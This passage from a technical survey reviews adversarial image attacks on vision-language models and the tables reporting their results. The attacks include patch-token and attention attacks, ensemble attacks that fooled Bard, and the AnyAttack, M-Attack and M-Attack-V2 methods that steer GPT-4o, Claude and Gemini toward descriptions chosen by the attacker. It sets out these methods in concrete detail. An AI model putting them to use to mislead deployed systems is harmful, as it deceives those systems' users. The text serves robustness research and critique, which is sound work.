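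Accuracy on OK-VQA fell by about a third for both models, while the caption scores fell by nearly half. Hu and colleagues suggest that question-answering models rely more on patterns in language and less on the image. Mei and colleagues later found some support for this in the language model's attention. From captioning to question answering, the output tokens' average attention to image tokens fell from 0.10 to 0.08, while their attention to the user's instruction rose from 0.35 to 0.47.

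Hu and colleagues also ran PRM on the class tokens alone, but measured the result only on segmentation. The model CAT-Seg scored 46.2 on clean images, 22.2 after the class-token attack and 4.2 after the attack on all tokens. This favours including the patch tokens, though one would most expect that on segmentation, where the model has to label every pixel.

Other comparisons suggest that the distance measure matters at least as much as the choice of tokens. An attack on all tokens using Euclidean distance left CAT-Seg at 27.3, which made it weaker than the cosine attack on class tokens alone. It was also weaker on the other six segmentation models in this test. Computing one cosine over all of a layer's tokens, concatenated into a single vector, gave 12.1.

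Attacking only a middle layer was also weaker, at 10.2. The published figures for attacking only the last layer look like a copying error, because six of the seven also appear in a different table, where they are the results of attacking all layers without random resizing.

### VT-Attack: three signals at once

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Visual Perception*, compared the two kinds of token on models that write text. Their method, VT-Attack, adds up three signals:

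- The feature signal pushes each patch token away from its clean value.
- The relation signal first sorts the clean patch tokens into clusters, which tend to follow the objects in the picture. It then pushes each token away from the centre of its own cluster.
- The semantic signal lowers the similarity between the class token and a caption of the image.

The relation signal addresses a possible weakness in the feature signal. Under the feature signal, a token from a dog's ear might move far from its original position but end up among the tokens from the dog's legs, so the language model would still receive ample information about the dog. In practice the two signals work almost equally well. Once a token is far from both its original position and its cluster's centre, the directions away from those two points are nearly the same.

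The next table shows the percentage of cases in which each attack made the model Otter give a wrong reply. Wang and colleagues judged the replies by hand. The perturbation budget was 8/255. Each task had ten prompts, and a typical general question was "Is there a mobile phone in this image?"

| Signal | Captions | General questions | Detailed descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.9 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
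| Output loss | 81.2 | 13.7 | 17.4 |
| Class token against caption | 86.0 | 31.5 | 65.7 |
| Patch-token features | 88.4 | 69.8 | 78.4 |
| Patch-token relations | 89.2 | 71.1 | 77.2 |
| All three | 91.4 | 71.5 | 82.8 |

Attacking the class token is within about three points of attacking the patch tokens on captions, but nearly 40 points behind on general questions. This fits the earlier finding that the patch tokens contain detail that isn't available in usable form in the class token. An attack that changes the overall impression of a scene can spoil a one-sentence caption but leave enough detail to answer a question about a phone. As in other studies, attacks using the output loss had little effect beyond the task they were optimised for.

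However, the three signals differ in both reference and measure, which confounds the comparison. The class-token signal is compared with a caption by cosine similarity, while the other two are compared with the clean image by either KL divergence or squared distance. Some of the gap could come from the text reference, which did worse than an image reference in the 2023 targeted attacks.

Wang and colleagues also attacked seven other models, and scored the attacks by the CLIP similarity between the original image and the caption the model wrote for the perturbed one. On LLaVA, the score fell from 31.9 to 22.8 with the class-token signal and to 20.8 with the feature signal. On BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which all have a Q-Former, the scores for the two signals differed by at most 0.4. InstructBLIP's Q-Former takes in 257 vectors, one more than a 16 × 16 grid of patches, which suggests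 that the class token is among them. If so, the mismatch between what CLIP trains and what the language model receives is mainly a problem for attacks on LLaVA-type models.

The attack sometimes did more than make LLaVA describe an image wrongly. LLaVA captioned one picture by repeating "the question" over and over, and when given another perturbed image, it failed to answer "What is artificial intelligence?", a question unrelated to the picture. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is LLaVA's simple projector, which passes on the corrupted tokens almost unfiltered. A user would notice such a breakdown, so it poses a different threat from a fluent, plausible mistake, though both count as successful attacks.

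### VEAttack and its two bounds

Mei and colleagues (2025) removed everything except the patch tokens. With P for the patch tokens of the CLIP encoder, their attack, VEAttack, looks for

min cos( P(x + δ), P(x) )

The attack needs no caption, text encoder or clusters. The paper also offers two mathematical results, meant to show that such an attack must reach the language model and that it beats an attack on the class token.

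For the first, let W be the matrix of a linear projector. Let Δz_v be the table of changes to the patch tokens, with one row for each patch, and Δz_m the resulting changes to the language model's inputs. Then Δz_m = Δz_v · W. The smallest singular value of W, written σ_min, is the least factor by which W can stretch a vector, so ‖rW‖ ≥ σ_min ‖r‖ for every row r. Squaring both sides, adding up the rows and taking the square root gives

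‖Δz_m‖ ≥ σ_min ‖Δz_v‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Mei and colleagues measured σ_min at about 0.597. At least 60% of the size of any change would therefore get through, and no change could vanish in the projector. The argument works because the projector widens each token from 1,024 numbers to 4,096. If it made them narrower, some changes would map to zero.

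The second result estimates how much an attack on the class token moves the patch tokens. The estimate is for a single attention layer with n patches, and assumes that every token attends to all n + 1 tokens with equal weight, 1/(n + 1). σ_V is the strength of the layer's value matrix, which transforms tokens before attention mixes them.

1. Suppose the attack aims to move the class token at the layer's output by a distance d.
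2. Tracing this back to the layer's input, the class token accounts for about d, because each layer adds its input to its output. Each patch token accounts for only about σ_V·d/(n + 1).
3. Running the layer forward with these changed inputs moves each patch token in three ways. Its attention to the class token contributes about σ_V·d/(n + 1), its attention to the other patches σ_V²·d/(n + 1), and its own changed input another σ_V·d/(n + 1).
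4. Each patch token therefore moves by at most about (2σ_V + σ_V²)·d/(n + 1). For n patches together, the size of the change is √n times this, or roughly (2σ_V + σ_V²)·d/√n.

If σ_V is 1, the total is 3d/√n. Mei and colleagues compare this with an attack that moves the patch tokens by d directly, and write the ratio of the two effects as at most

(3 + ε_V)/√n_v

where n_v is the number of patches and ε_V is meant to be a small correction. With 256 patches the ratio is 3/16, or about 0.19, so the class-token attack would reach the language model with less than a fifth of the force.

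### Testing the assumptions

The correction isn't small. Mei and colleagues measured σ_V at 1.23, so the numerator is 2 × 1.23 + 1.23² ≈ 3.97 and the ratio is about 0.25 for 256 patches. With the 576 patches of LLaVA-1.5's encoder, the ratio would be 0.17. Neither change affects the conclusion, which depends more on other assumptions.

The ratio is calculated for two attacks that begin with a change of the same size, d. But an attacker's limit is on changes to pixels, and the same limit may allow different amounts of movement in the two kinds of token. If a search could move the class token by 40 units and the whole set of patch tokens by only 20, the class-token attack might move the patch tokens by up to 7.5 units, which is 38% of 20. If the patch tokens could move by 80, the figure would be 9%. The proof also covers only one layer, on the assumption that changes keep their size through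 all the others.

Mei and colleagues provide better evidence than the bound. They measured both attacks at equal pixel budgets, and the class-token attack moved the patch tokens much less than the other attack did.

The first result assumes a linear projector, as in the original LLaVA. The experiments use LLaVA-1.5, whose projector is a two-layer network with a nonlinear function between the layers. Many such functions can map different inputs to nearly the same output. One that turns every negative number into zero, for example, gives the same output for −1 and −5. The smallest singular value of a matrix therefore no longer guarantees anything about the whole projector. The measured change in the language model's inputs did grow with the change in the patch tokens, so the claim may hold in practice even without a proof.

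The most serious problem is that both results concern the size of a change, but an attack has to change the meaning conveyed to the language model. If that meaning depends on a token's direction, a smaller change can do more harm than a larger one. For example, moving a token from (10, 0) to (20, 0) changes it by 10 units without changing its direction. Moving it from (10, 0) to (7.1, 7.1) changes it by only 7.7 units but turns it by 45°.

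### Which token, and which distance

We can test this with the ablation on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table gives the scores after each attack at 2/255 and 4/255, and a lower score means a stronger attack. In POPE, the model must say whether a given object is in the picture. The POPE score is F1, which combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the objects present that it finds.

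| Signal | COCO CIDEr, 2/255 | 4/255 | VQAv2 accuracy, 2/255 | 4/255 | POPE F1, 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 115.5 | 115.5 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Class token, cosine | 43.6 | 25.5 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 69.4 | 59.1 |
| Both, cosine | 22.0 | 10.5 | 46.4 | 42.0 | 59.2 | 46.0 |
| Patch tokens, cosine | 10.8 | 7.1 | 42.9 | 38.4 | 47.5 | 42.8 |
| Patch tokens, Euclidean | 46.9 | 39.6 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 62.1 | 64.3 |
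| Patch tokens, KL divergence | 70.0 | 34.3 | 59.4 | 33.2 | 70.0 | 60.5 |

With the cosine, attacking the patch tokens alone works best in every column. Adding the class token weakens the attack, presumably because the two objectives require different changes to the same pixels. The advantage on captions is largest at the smaller budget, where the patch-token attack cuts the CIDEr score by 91% and the class-token attack cuts it by 62%. At 4/255 the cuts are 94% and 78%, and the class-token attack's captions, which score 25.5, are already poor descriptions.

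Maximising Euclidean distance on the patch tokens leaves the CIDEr score at 39.6, a weaker attack than the class-token attack with cosine, which leaves it at 25.5. This fits the theory poorly, because the two bounds concern Euclidean size and suggest that the patch-token attack should do very well. The class token's lead here does not come from the cosine, since squared Euclidean distance gives almost the same result, 25.2. Choosing patch tokens therefore helps only with a suitable distance, as Hu and colleagues also found on segmentation.

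Mei and colleagues suggest that the Euclidean search may concentrate its changes in a few dimensions that have little effect on the projector's output. They also write that the cosine is best on every dataset and budget, but in their table KL divergence does better on VQAv2 at 4/255, where it lowers accuracy to 33.2%, compared with 38.4% for the cosine.

### Beside attacks on the full model

An attacker with full access can optimise the output loss for the exact task. The next table compares this with the patch-token signal on LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255. The rows show what the attacker optimised, and the columns show the task the model was then given.

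| Images optimised with | COCO captions, CIDEr | VQAv2, accuracy | OK-VQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| Output loss on COCO captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| Output loss on VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| Output loss on OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| Patch tokens | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

On both question sets, the output loss is stronger when it matches the task and weaker when it doesn't, even if the mismatch is only between the two question sets. On captions, the patch-token attack is stronger than this particular output-loss search, whether or not the loss matches the task. It is weaker than the combination of searches that Schlarmann and Hein used, which reduced the CIDEr score to 3.1 and cut accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in images, to zero, compared with 10.1% under the patch-token attack.

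The combined search is stronger but takes more computing time. Mei and colleagues estimate that it would need 41.9 hours for the full COCO test, while their attack, VEAttack, took 8.5 hours at the same pixel budget, a saving of about fivefold. Their claim of an eightfold saving compares the combined search with a version of VEAttack that ran half as many rounds at twice the pixel budget and took 5.3 hours.

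Extending the signal to the language model's hidden states more than tripled the running time. It improved the attack on Flickr30K from 6.3 to 5.4 but made it slightly worse on COCO. Attacks meant to spoil captions evidently gain little from using signals beyond the encoder.

### Where the patch tokens did not win

Mei and colleagues compared VEAttack with VT-Attack and with an untargeted version of MF-ii, which lowers the class token's similarity to its clean value. The table gives scores at 4/255, averaged over OpenFlamingo and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5.

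| Dataset | Clean | Class token | VT-Attack | VEAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 104.8 | 21.2 | 18.0 | 5.8 |
| Flickr30K captions | 71.6 | 17.1 | 13.6 | 5.1 |
| TextVQA | 33.3 | 11.2 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| VQAv2 | 66.2 | 45.0 | 26.5 | 36.3 |
| POPE | 78.1 | 55.8 | 63.3 | 49.0 |

VT-Attack is clearly stronger on VQAv2, but its lead comes entirely from the two LLaVA models, where it lowers accuracy to about 21%, compared with about 38% for VEAttack. VEAttack is stronger on OpenFlamingo and, at 2/255, on average. VT-Attack ran for ten times as many rounds, which may explain some of the difference. It may also make LLaVA break down more often, which would lower accuracy further because a model that repeats "the question" gets no answers right, while guessing still gets many common questions right. Counting wrong answers and gibberish separately would show whether this is happening.

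The POPE row in the table differs from the published one. Mei and colleagues give the class-token attack an average of 45.0, which would make it stronger than VEAttack at 49.0. But the scores for the three models are 48.1, 61.6 and 57.8, which average 55.8. The published POPE average matches the one for VQAv2, and the same is true at 2/255, so both were probably copied from the wrong row. With the averages corrected, VEAttack is the strongest of the three attacks on POPE.

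The low POPE F1 scores don't show that the attack makes models hallucinate, contrary to the paper's interpretation. On a set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, a model that ignores the image and always answers "yes" scores 66.7. One that ignores the image and answers "yes" 37% of the time scores about 43, close to LLaVA-1.5-7B's 42.8. A low F1 can therefore mean that the model overlooks objects that are there rather than inventing ones that aren't.

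MiniGPT-4 may be another exception. When Mei and colleagues attacked the model's own encoder at 8/255, the class-token attack lowered the CIDEr score to 5.4, while VEAttack lowered it only to 10.0. This would fit the idea that a Q-Former passes on damage to the class token. But the evidence is weak. The class-token attack does more damage on some of the other caption measures and VEAttack does more on the rest, and the paper's text gives 13.7 for the result listed as 10.0 in its table.

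### Attacks on attention, and encoders trained without captions

A vision transformer also offers a signal that is not a token at all. In each layer, the attention matrix A records how much each token draws on every other. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, multiply each entry of the clean matrix by the matching entry of the perturbed one and minimise the sum:

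min Σᵣ Σ꜀ A(x)ᵣ꜀ · A(x + δ)ᵣ꜀

The sum covers only attention between patches. Suppose a patch gives three others attention of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the attack leaves these values unchanged, the patch contributes 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. If the attack swaps the first and last values, the contribution drops to 0.07 + 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.18. The search thus moves attention away from the patches that originally received the most.

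They compared this with a signal that pushes the encoder's output embedding away from its clean value, and with a combination of the two. A stronger attack raises the success rate or depth error and lowers the CIDEr score or segmentation overlap.

| Task and measure | Budget | Clean | Embedding | Attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, success rate (%) | 2/255 | – | 97.9 | 86.4 | 98.4 |
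| Caption retrieval, top ten, success rate (%) | 2/255 | – | 97.4 | 74.8 | 97.7 |
| Captioning with BLIP-2, CIDEr | 8/255 | 129.1 | 19.4 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Segmentation, overlap (%) | 8/255 | 45.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Depth estimation, error | 8/255 | 0.46 | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.34 |

The embedding signal works better for classification and retrieval, and the attention signal works better for captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. Silva and colleagues' explanation is that a classifier uses one overall representation of the image, while the last three tasks depend on how its parts relate to one another.

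The division is not sharp, since either signal reduces CLIP's classification accuracy to 1% or below at a budget of 8/255. The patch-token attack by Mei and colleagues was also effective on classification. Averaged over twelve datasets, it cut a CLIP classifier's accuracy from 58.8% to 7.3%, while an attack on the class token using squared distance cut it only to 12.3%. Attacking the patches evidently damages much of the information that the class token collects from them. Silva and colleagues didn't test a cosine signal on patch tokens, so it is unclear whether attention is the better signal for captioning or only better than the embedding signal they tested.

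Silva and colleagues ran the segmentation and depth tests on DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues study the general case in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, using 18 such encoders, the largest with over a billion parameters. They call an attack task-specific if its gradient passes through the part of the system that performs the task, and task-agnostic if it uses only the encoder's features.

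Pulfer and colleagues report that task-specific attacks are the strongest on their own task but transfer poorly to others. In one example, an attack on the classifier makes it label a horse as a cow, while after an attack on segmentation the classifier still labels it a horse. A task-agnostic attack disrupts both tasks, and the classifier labels the horse as a cat. The weakness of the output loss on new tasks is therefore not limited to language models or CLIP.

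### From one encoder to another

Attacks on an encoder's features transfer well between tasks, but much less reliably between encoders. Mei and colleagues optimised images on LLaVA's CLIP encoder with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on models with other encoders. Qwen-VL's CIDEr score fell only from 138.5 to 131.2, and mPLUG-Owl2's from 132.3 to 124.9. MiniGPT-4's fell further, from 96.7 to 55.2. Images optimised on Qwen-VL's encoder cut Qwen-VL's own score to 19.3 but had no effect on LLaVA or OpenFlamingo. VT-Attack did no better from the same starting points. Images optimised on an adversarially trained encoder transferred further.

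The attention attack has the same limitation. When Silva and colleagues optimised images on CLIP and tested retrieval on ALBEF, TCL and a convolutional CLIP model, no version of their attack fooled caption retrieval more than 7% of the time.

PRM transferred better, at least among relatives of CLIP, as its effect on LLaVA shows. Unlike VEAttack, it uses every layer of the encoder and resizes the image at random during the search, and both differences may matter here. The surrogate's training also matters. When Hu and colleagues ran PRM on an encoder of the same design as CLIP's but trained to classify ImageNet photographs, CAT-Seg still scored 24.4, compared with 4.2 when the surrogate was CLIP.

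## 2023–2026: commercial models, and why matching whole images was not enough

Companies rarely say which vision encoder their large commercial chatbots use, and attacks on one encoder's features had transferred poorly to others. Researchers first responded by attacking several public encoders at once. From 2025, they also changed which parts of the images the attacker compares.

### Bard and the ensemble of surrogates

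In September 2023, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google’s Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, sent Google's chatbot 100 perturbed photographs with the request "Describe this image". The perturbation budget was 16/255. They compared two signals. The embedding attack looked for

max Σᵢ ‖ fᵢ(x + δ) − fᵢ(x) ‖²  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are three public vision encoders: an ordinary image classifier's, CLIP's and BLIP-2's. The other attack used the output loss. It made a chosen sentence more likely on three open models that write text, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4.

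An attack counted as successful if Bard misidentified the main object, whatever it said instead. Mistakes about colour, number or background did not qualify. The embedding attack succeeded on 22% of the images and the output-loss attack on 10%. Bard refused to answer for another 5% of images under the embedding attack and 1% under the output-loss attack. It did not misidentify the main object in any of the clean photographs.

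Dong and colleagues suggest that vision encoders resemble one another more than language models do, especially when the commercial language model is much larger than the open ones. This fits other transfer tests, where the output loss also performed weakly. But the three open models in the output-loss attack have nearly the same vision encoder, while the embedding attack used three different ones, so the variety of encoders could explain part of the 12-point difference.

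That variety was the purpose of the ensemble. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one encoder has little effect on the other two, so summing the signals steers the search towards changes that disturb all three. The search method, from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), also looks for perturbations around which every surrogate's loss is flat, because a slightly different model is then less likely to undo the effect. In a test on 20 images, perturbations built from a single encoder misled Bard on at most one image, those from pairs on two or three, and those from all three encoders on four. This is the expected trend, but it rests on a handful of images.

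The 100 images from the embedding attack also misled GPT-4V 45% of the time, Bing Chat 26% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86%. Bing Chat refused another 30% of them. When Dong and colleagues reworded the request to describe the picture, the images that had fooled Bard still fooled it, but the researchers did not ask about particular details.

All of these attacks were untargeted. Bard described a stone castle as two men and a panda's face as a woman's, but the attacker had not chosen either description. Making a commercial model give a description the attacker had chosen proved much harder.

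### AnyAttack: a generator trained on unlabelled images

Most targeted attacks since 2023 have started from MF-ii, which matches the perturbed image to a picture of the target and runs a new search for each image. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, instead trained a network, the generator, to produce the perturbation in one pass. Each training step works as follows:

1. A frozen CLIP encoder E turns a picture x into an embedding.
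2. The generator G turns that embedding into a noise pattern δ.
3. The software adds δ to an unrelated picture r.
4. The encoder reads r + δ, and training adjusts the generator so that the result resembles the embedding of x.

The objective is

min L( E(r + δ), E(x) ),  where δ = G(E(x))

The picture x provides both the input and the correct answer, so training needs no labels or captions. This let Zhang and colleagues use LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images from the web. L has the same contrastive form as CLIP's loss, so r + δ must resemble x more than it resembles the other pictures in the batch. They also added the same noise to several pictures, which stops the generator from relying on a particular background. They then fine-tuned the generator on a smaller dataset, with two more encoders in some versions.

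They present this as an alternative to supervision by a target image. However, the formula is nearly the same as MF-ii's, with x as the target and r as the image under attack. The larger change is that the generator does not take r as input, so it produces the same pattern whether the image shows a castle or a panda. This is fast, but the pattern cannot build on anything already in the image.

The table compares AnyAttack with MF-ii and the best of several attacks that Zhang and colleagues adapted from image classifiers. The retrieval score averages how often the target's captions rank near the top in a search with the perturbed image, and vice versa. CIDEr measures how closely the model's caption matches captions of the target. In every row, a higher figure means a stronger attack.

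| Test | MF-ii | Best adapted attack | AnyAttack, CLIP only | AnyAttack, two more encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, larger CLIP model (%) | 0.8 | 15.2 | 17.3 | 33.7 |
| Entailment (%) | 6.5 | 24.8 | 17.5 | 44.8 |
| Captions, InstructBLIP (CIDEr) | 3.4 | 11.8 | 7.0 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (%) | 0 | 5 | – | 31 |
| GPT-4o mini (%) | 2 | 28 | – | 38 |

Without the extra encoders, AnyAttack scores lower than the strongest adapted attack on entailment and captions. Pre-training helped, since a generator trained from scratch on the smaller dataset did much worse, but most of AnyAttack's lead comes from the extra encoders. Even the best caption score, 20.3, is far below the roughly 100 that a good description scores, so InstructBLIP rarely described the target well.

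Zhang and colleagues gave the two commercial models the target's caption and asked whether it was highly relevant, partially relevant or not relevant to the image. Either of the first two answers counted as success. The low scores for MF-ii show that the question rarely produces a success by itself. Still, agreeing that a given caption is partially relevant is much easier than writing that caption unprompted.

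### M-Attack: what failed attacks looked like

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, began with the failures of MF-ii, AnyAttack and the method used on Bard. They noticed that the victim models' answers were often vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The table gives the percentage of failed attacks that produced vague answers.

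| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MF-ii | 6 | 11 | 45 |
| AnyAttack | 13 | 13 | 76 |
| Method used on Bard | 21 | 29 | 75 |

The paper puts this at around 20%, which is roughly right for GPT-4o and Claude but far too low for Gemini. In these cases, the perturbation had evidently changed what the victim model received without adding anything specific that the model could name.

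Li and colleagues also concluded that the failed perturbations lacked structure and detail, because their values followed a nearly uniform distribution. The distribution alone can't show this, since shuffling the pixels of a sharp drawing destroys the drawing but leaves the distribution unchanged. Their pictures of the perturbations are better evidence. The perturbations from MF-ii show almost no recognisable content, while those from AnyAttack and the Bard method show rough shapes without fine detail.

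They argued that matching whole images in embedding space doesn't force the perturbation to contain the target's details. The surrogate's embedding of the perturbed image can move close to the target's while the pixels contain little that another model would recognise.

### Comparing crops instead of whole images

M-Attack keeps MF-ii's signal and changes what goes into the encoder. In each round, it cuts a random rectangle out of the perturbed image, enlarges it to full size and compares it with the target or a random crop of the target. With surrogate encoders f₁ to f_m, the attacker looks for

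max (1/m) Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(crop(x + δ)), fⱼ(crop′(target)) )

where crop and crop′ change in every round.

When an attack matches whole images, the search has to satisfy one condition per encoder, and it can do so with many small changes that work only in combination. A crop that removes part of the image may break that combination, so the remaining part must resemble the target by itself. Over hundreds of rounds, many different parts of the image have to resemble the target, so the target's details end up in many places.

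The crops also overlap, which concentrates their shared content in the middle. For example, if every crop spans three quarters of the image's width and height, the centre is in all of them, but a point one eighth of the way in from the top and left edges is in only a quarter. The search therefore refines the centre in every round and gives each part near the edge fewer, more varied updates.

This also partly compensates for the class token's weakness with spatial detail. M-Attack still uses CLIP's image embedding, but when the input is a crop, the embedding describes only that region. A sequence of crops can therefore convey local information without patch tokens.

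Li and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the method. Cropping the perturbed image was essential, while cropping the target made little difference. Rotating or shifting the image, which also cuts off part of it, worked reasonably well, but changing its colours did not. The benefit therefore seems to come from losing part of the image, because if varying the input were enough, changing the colours would have helped too. Cropping was also the most important part of MAA, the 2025 attack on retrieval models.

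The ensemble mattered too. Replacing it with a single encoder reduced the success rates by about 40%.

### The highest similarity and the lowest success

Li and colleagues then used the surrogates to measure the similarity between the whole perturbed image and the whole target. Matching whole images produced the highest similarity, as expected, since it optimises this quantity directly, but it had the lowest success rate on commercial models. Versions that cropped the perturbed image reached lower similarity and misled the commercial models far more often.

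The same reversal had appeared in 2023 with the text target of MF-it. The modality gap was one possible explanation then, but it can't explain the M-Attack result, because every version of that attack compares images with images. Overfitting to the surrogate could explain both results. The gap may still have been a cause in 2023, but the reversal can occur without it.

Similarity on a surrogate is therefore a poor way to choose between attack methods, though it may still be a useful guide within one method. M-Attack's success rate rose by about ten points on Gemini and Claude with 200 extra rounds of search, so optimizing similarity further helped. But an image can become similar to the target in ways that other models share or in ways that they don't, and the cosine score doesn't distinguish between them. Cropping makes it harder for the search to find similarities that other models don't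 share.

The paper also offers a theoretical reason for local matching. It treats each image as a set of patches and claims that, under mild conditions, the smallest possible mismatch between the patches is no larger than the mismatch between the two whole-image vectors. This is doubtful in the simplest case, where the whole-image vector is an average of the patches. If a source has patch values 0 and 10 and a target has values 5 and 5, their averages match exactly, yet each source patch is 5 away from its counterpart. Local matching is useful here because it gives a larger mismatch, exposing a difference that the averages hide. A smaller mismatch would also be an odd explanation for the method's success, given that the version with the best whole-image match did worst.

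### What counts as success

M-Attack's reported success rates are 95% on GPT-4.5 and 94% on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Li and colleagues also introduced a stricter measure, the keyword matching rate. People label each target image with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and GPT-4o checks which of them, or their synonyms, appear in the victim model's description. The measure has three levels, which require a match for at least 25%, at least 50% or all of the keywords.

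In the cake example, "a child at a table" matches one of the three keywords and passes only the lowest level. "A child with a cake" matches two and also passes the middle level. Only a description that also mentions eating passes the strictest level. The table gives the results (%) for 100 images with a budget of 16/255.

| Attack and victim | Success according to judge | 25% of keywords | 50% | 100% |
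|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, GPT-4.5 | 95 | 82 | 53 | 15 |
| M-Attack, o1 | 94 | 83 | 67 | 20 |
| M-Attack, GPT-4o | 95 | 82 | 54 | 13 |
| M-Attack, Gemini 2.0 | 78 | 75 | 53 | 11 |
| M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | 29 | 31 | 18 | 3 |
| M-Attack, Claude 3.7 | 37 | 30 | 16 | 3 |
| AnyAttack, GPT-4o | 42 | 44 | 20 | 4 |
| Method used on Bard, GPT-4o | 9 | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| MF-ii, GPT-4o | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

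GPT-4.5 mentioned every keyword for 15% of the images, although the judge counted 95% as successes. The strictest level, which requires every keyword, is probably too strict as the only measure, since a short, correct description of the target itself could omit one. But the judge's criterion is lenient. The victim model describes both the perturbed image and the target, a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counts as a success. Under the judge's instructions, descriptions that score from 0.3 to 0.5 share a general theme but are not highly similar, and "same subject" begins at 0.5.

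A larger test on 1,000 images shows how much depends on this pass mark. The figures are again success rates (%).

| Pass mark | GPT-4o, AnyAttack | GPT-4o, M-Attack | Gemini 2.0, M-Attack | Claude 3.5, AnyAttack | Claude 3.5, M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41.9 | 86.8 | 76.3 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 61.4 | 44.4 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 39.9 | 28.4 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

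On GPT-4o, raising the pass mark from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers M-Attack's success rate by about 25 percentage points and removes four fifths of AnyAttack's successes. M-Attack's advantage therefore grows under the stricter criterion, and around 60% is a fairer estimate of how often it made GPT-4o name the target's subject. Neither attack often made Claude 3.5 do so.

These rates can't be compared directly with the 22% on Bard, because that test counted any wrong main object as a success. The Bard images misled GPT-4V 45% of the time under the same rule, but the same search method succeeded only 9% of the time on GPT-4o when it was aimed at a specific target.

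Reasoning gave little protection. Li and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model receives the same corrupted image features as its ordinary counterpart and then works through the problem in text. Claude's resistance seems to depend more on the choice of surrogates. Removing one encoder from the surrogate ensemble cut M-Attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%, but on GPT-4o only from 95% to 91%.

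### M-Attack-V2: crops that pull in different directions

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), the same group, Zhao, Li and colleagues, found that M-Attack's search was surprisingly unstable. They compared the gradients from successive crops on the pixels that both crops contained. The cosine similarity was close to zero, so the gradient from one crop was almost no help in predicting how the next would change those pixels.

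Part of the cause is the fixed grid of the vision transformer. Moving a crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch, which changes the attention between patches and then the gradient for the whole image. The gradients also have large values at only a few pixels, so two similar patterns barely match if they are slightly misaligned. With the target held fixed, the similarity between two crops' gradients fell below 0.1 once the crops shared less than 80% of the total area they covered. A convolutional network, which has no such grid, gave much more consistent gradients.

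Cropping the target image added another source of instability because it changed the goal of the search, whereas cropping the perturbed image changes which part of it the search improves. One round might try to match the child's face and the next a piece of tablecloth. This fits the earlier finding that target crops contributed little.

M-Attack-V2 makes four changes:

- It averages the gradients of several crops before each update.
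- It replaces the drastic target crops with mild changes to the target and to a few auxiliary images that resemble it.
- It keeps a running average of past gradients, so that earlier crops continue to influence the search.
- It uses a new ensemble of encoders with different patch sizes.

The argument for averaging treats each crop's gradient as a shared direction μ plus an error particular to that crop. If the errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean over K crops is at most

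σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

With uncorrelated errors, 25 crops reduce the variance to 4% of its original value. With ρ = 0.1, they reduce it only to about 14%, and no number of crops can bring this bound below 10%. The second term is a shared error that averaging cannot remove, because ρ measures correlation after μ has been subtracted. Zhao and colleagues instead describe this term as the useful direction that the crops share.

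Single gradients can have low similarity and still share a useful direction. If the shared component μ accounts for 1% of each gradient's squared length and the errors are uncorrelated, the cosine between two single gradients is about 0.01, while the cosine between two averages over 25 crops is about 0.20. In practice, M-Attack-V2 raised the similarity between rounds from near zero to around 0.2. The perturbation still has to work across many random crops, but each update now has to suit several of them at once.

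Averaging removes noise caused by cropping, but not the surrogates' own biases. If the same quirk of an encoder affects the result for every crop, that quirk is part of μ, and only other encoders can correct it.

The auxiliary images serve a similar purpose to the extra captions in Set-level Guidance Attack. Several pictures of children eating cake define the target less rigidly than one photograph does. Zhao and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far these images can move the goal away from the original target. This limit is lower than the one for drastic crops only if the auxiliary images are close enough to the target.

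On GPT-4o, M-Attack-V2 raised the success rate from M-Attack's 95% to 99%, and the rate at the strictest keyword level from 13% to 40%. Most of the improvement was therefore in detail, which the judge's lenient criterion barely captured. On the reasoning version of Claude 3.7, the success rate rose from 35% to 67% and the strictest keyword rate from 6% to 11%. M-Attack-V2 also outperformed M-Attack in a 2026 re-test on newer models.

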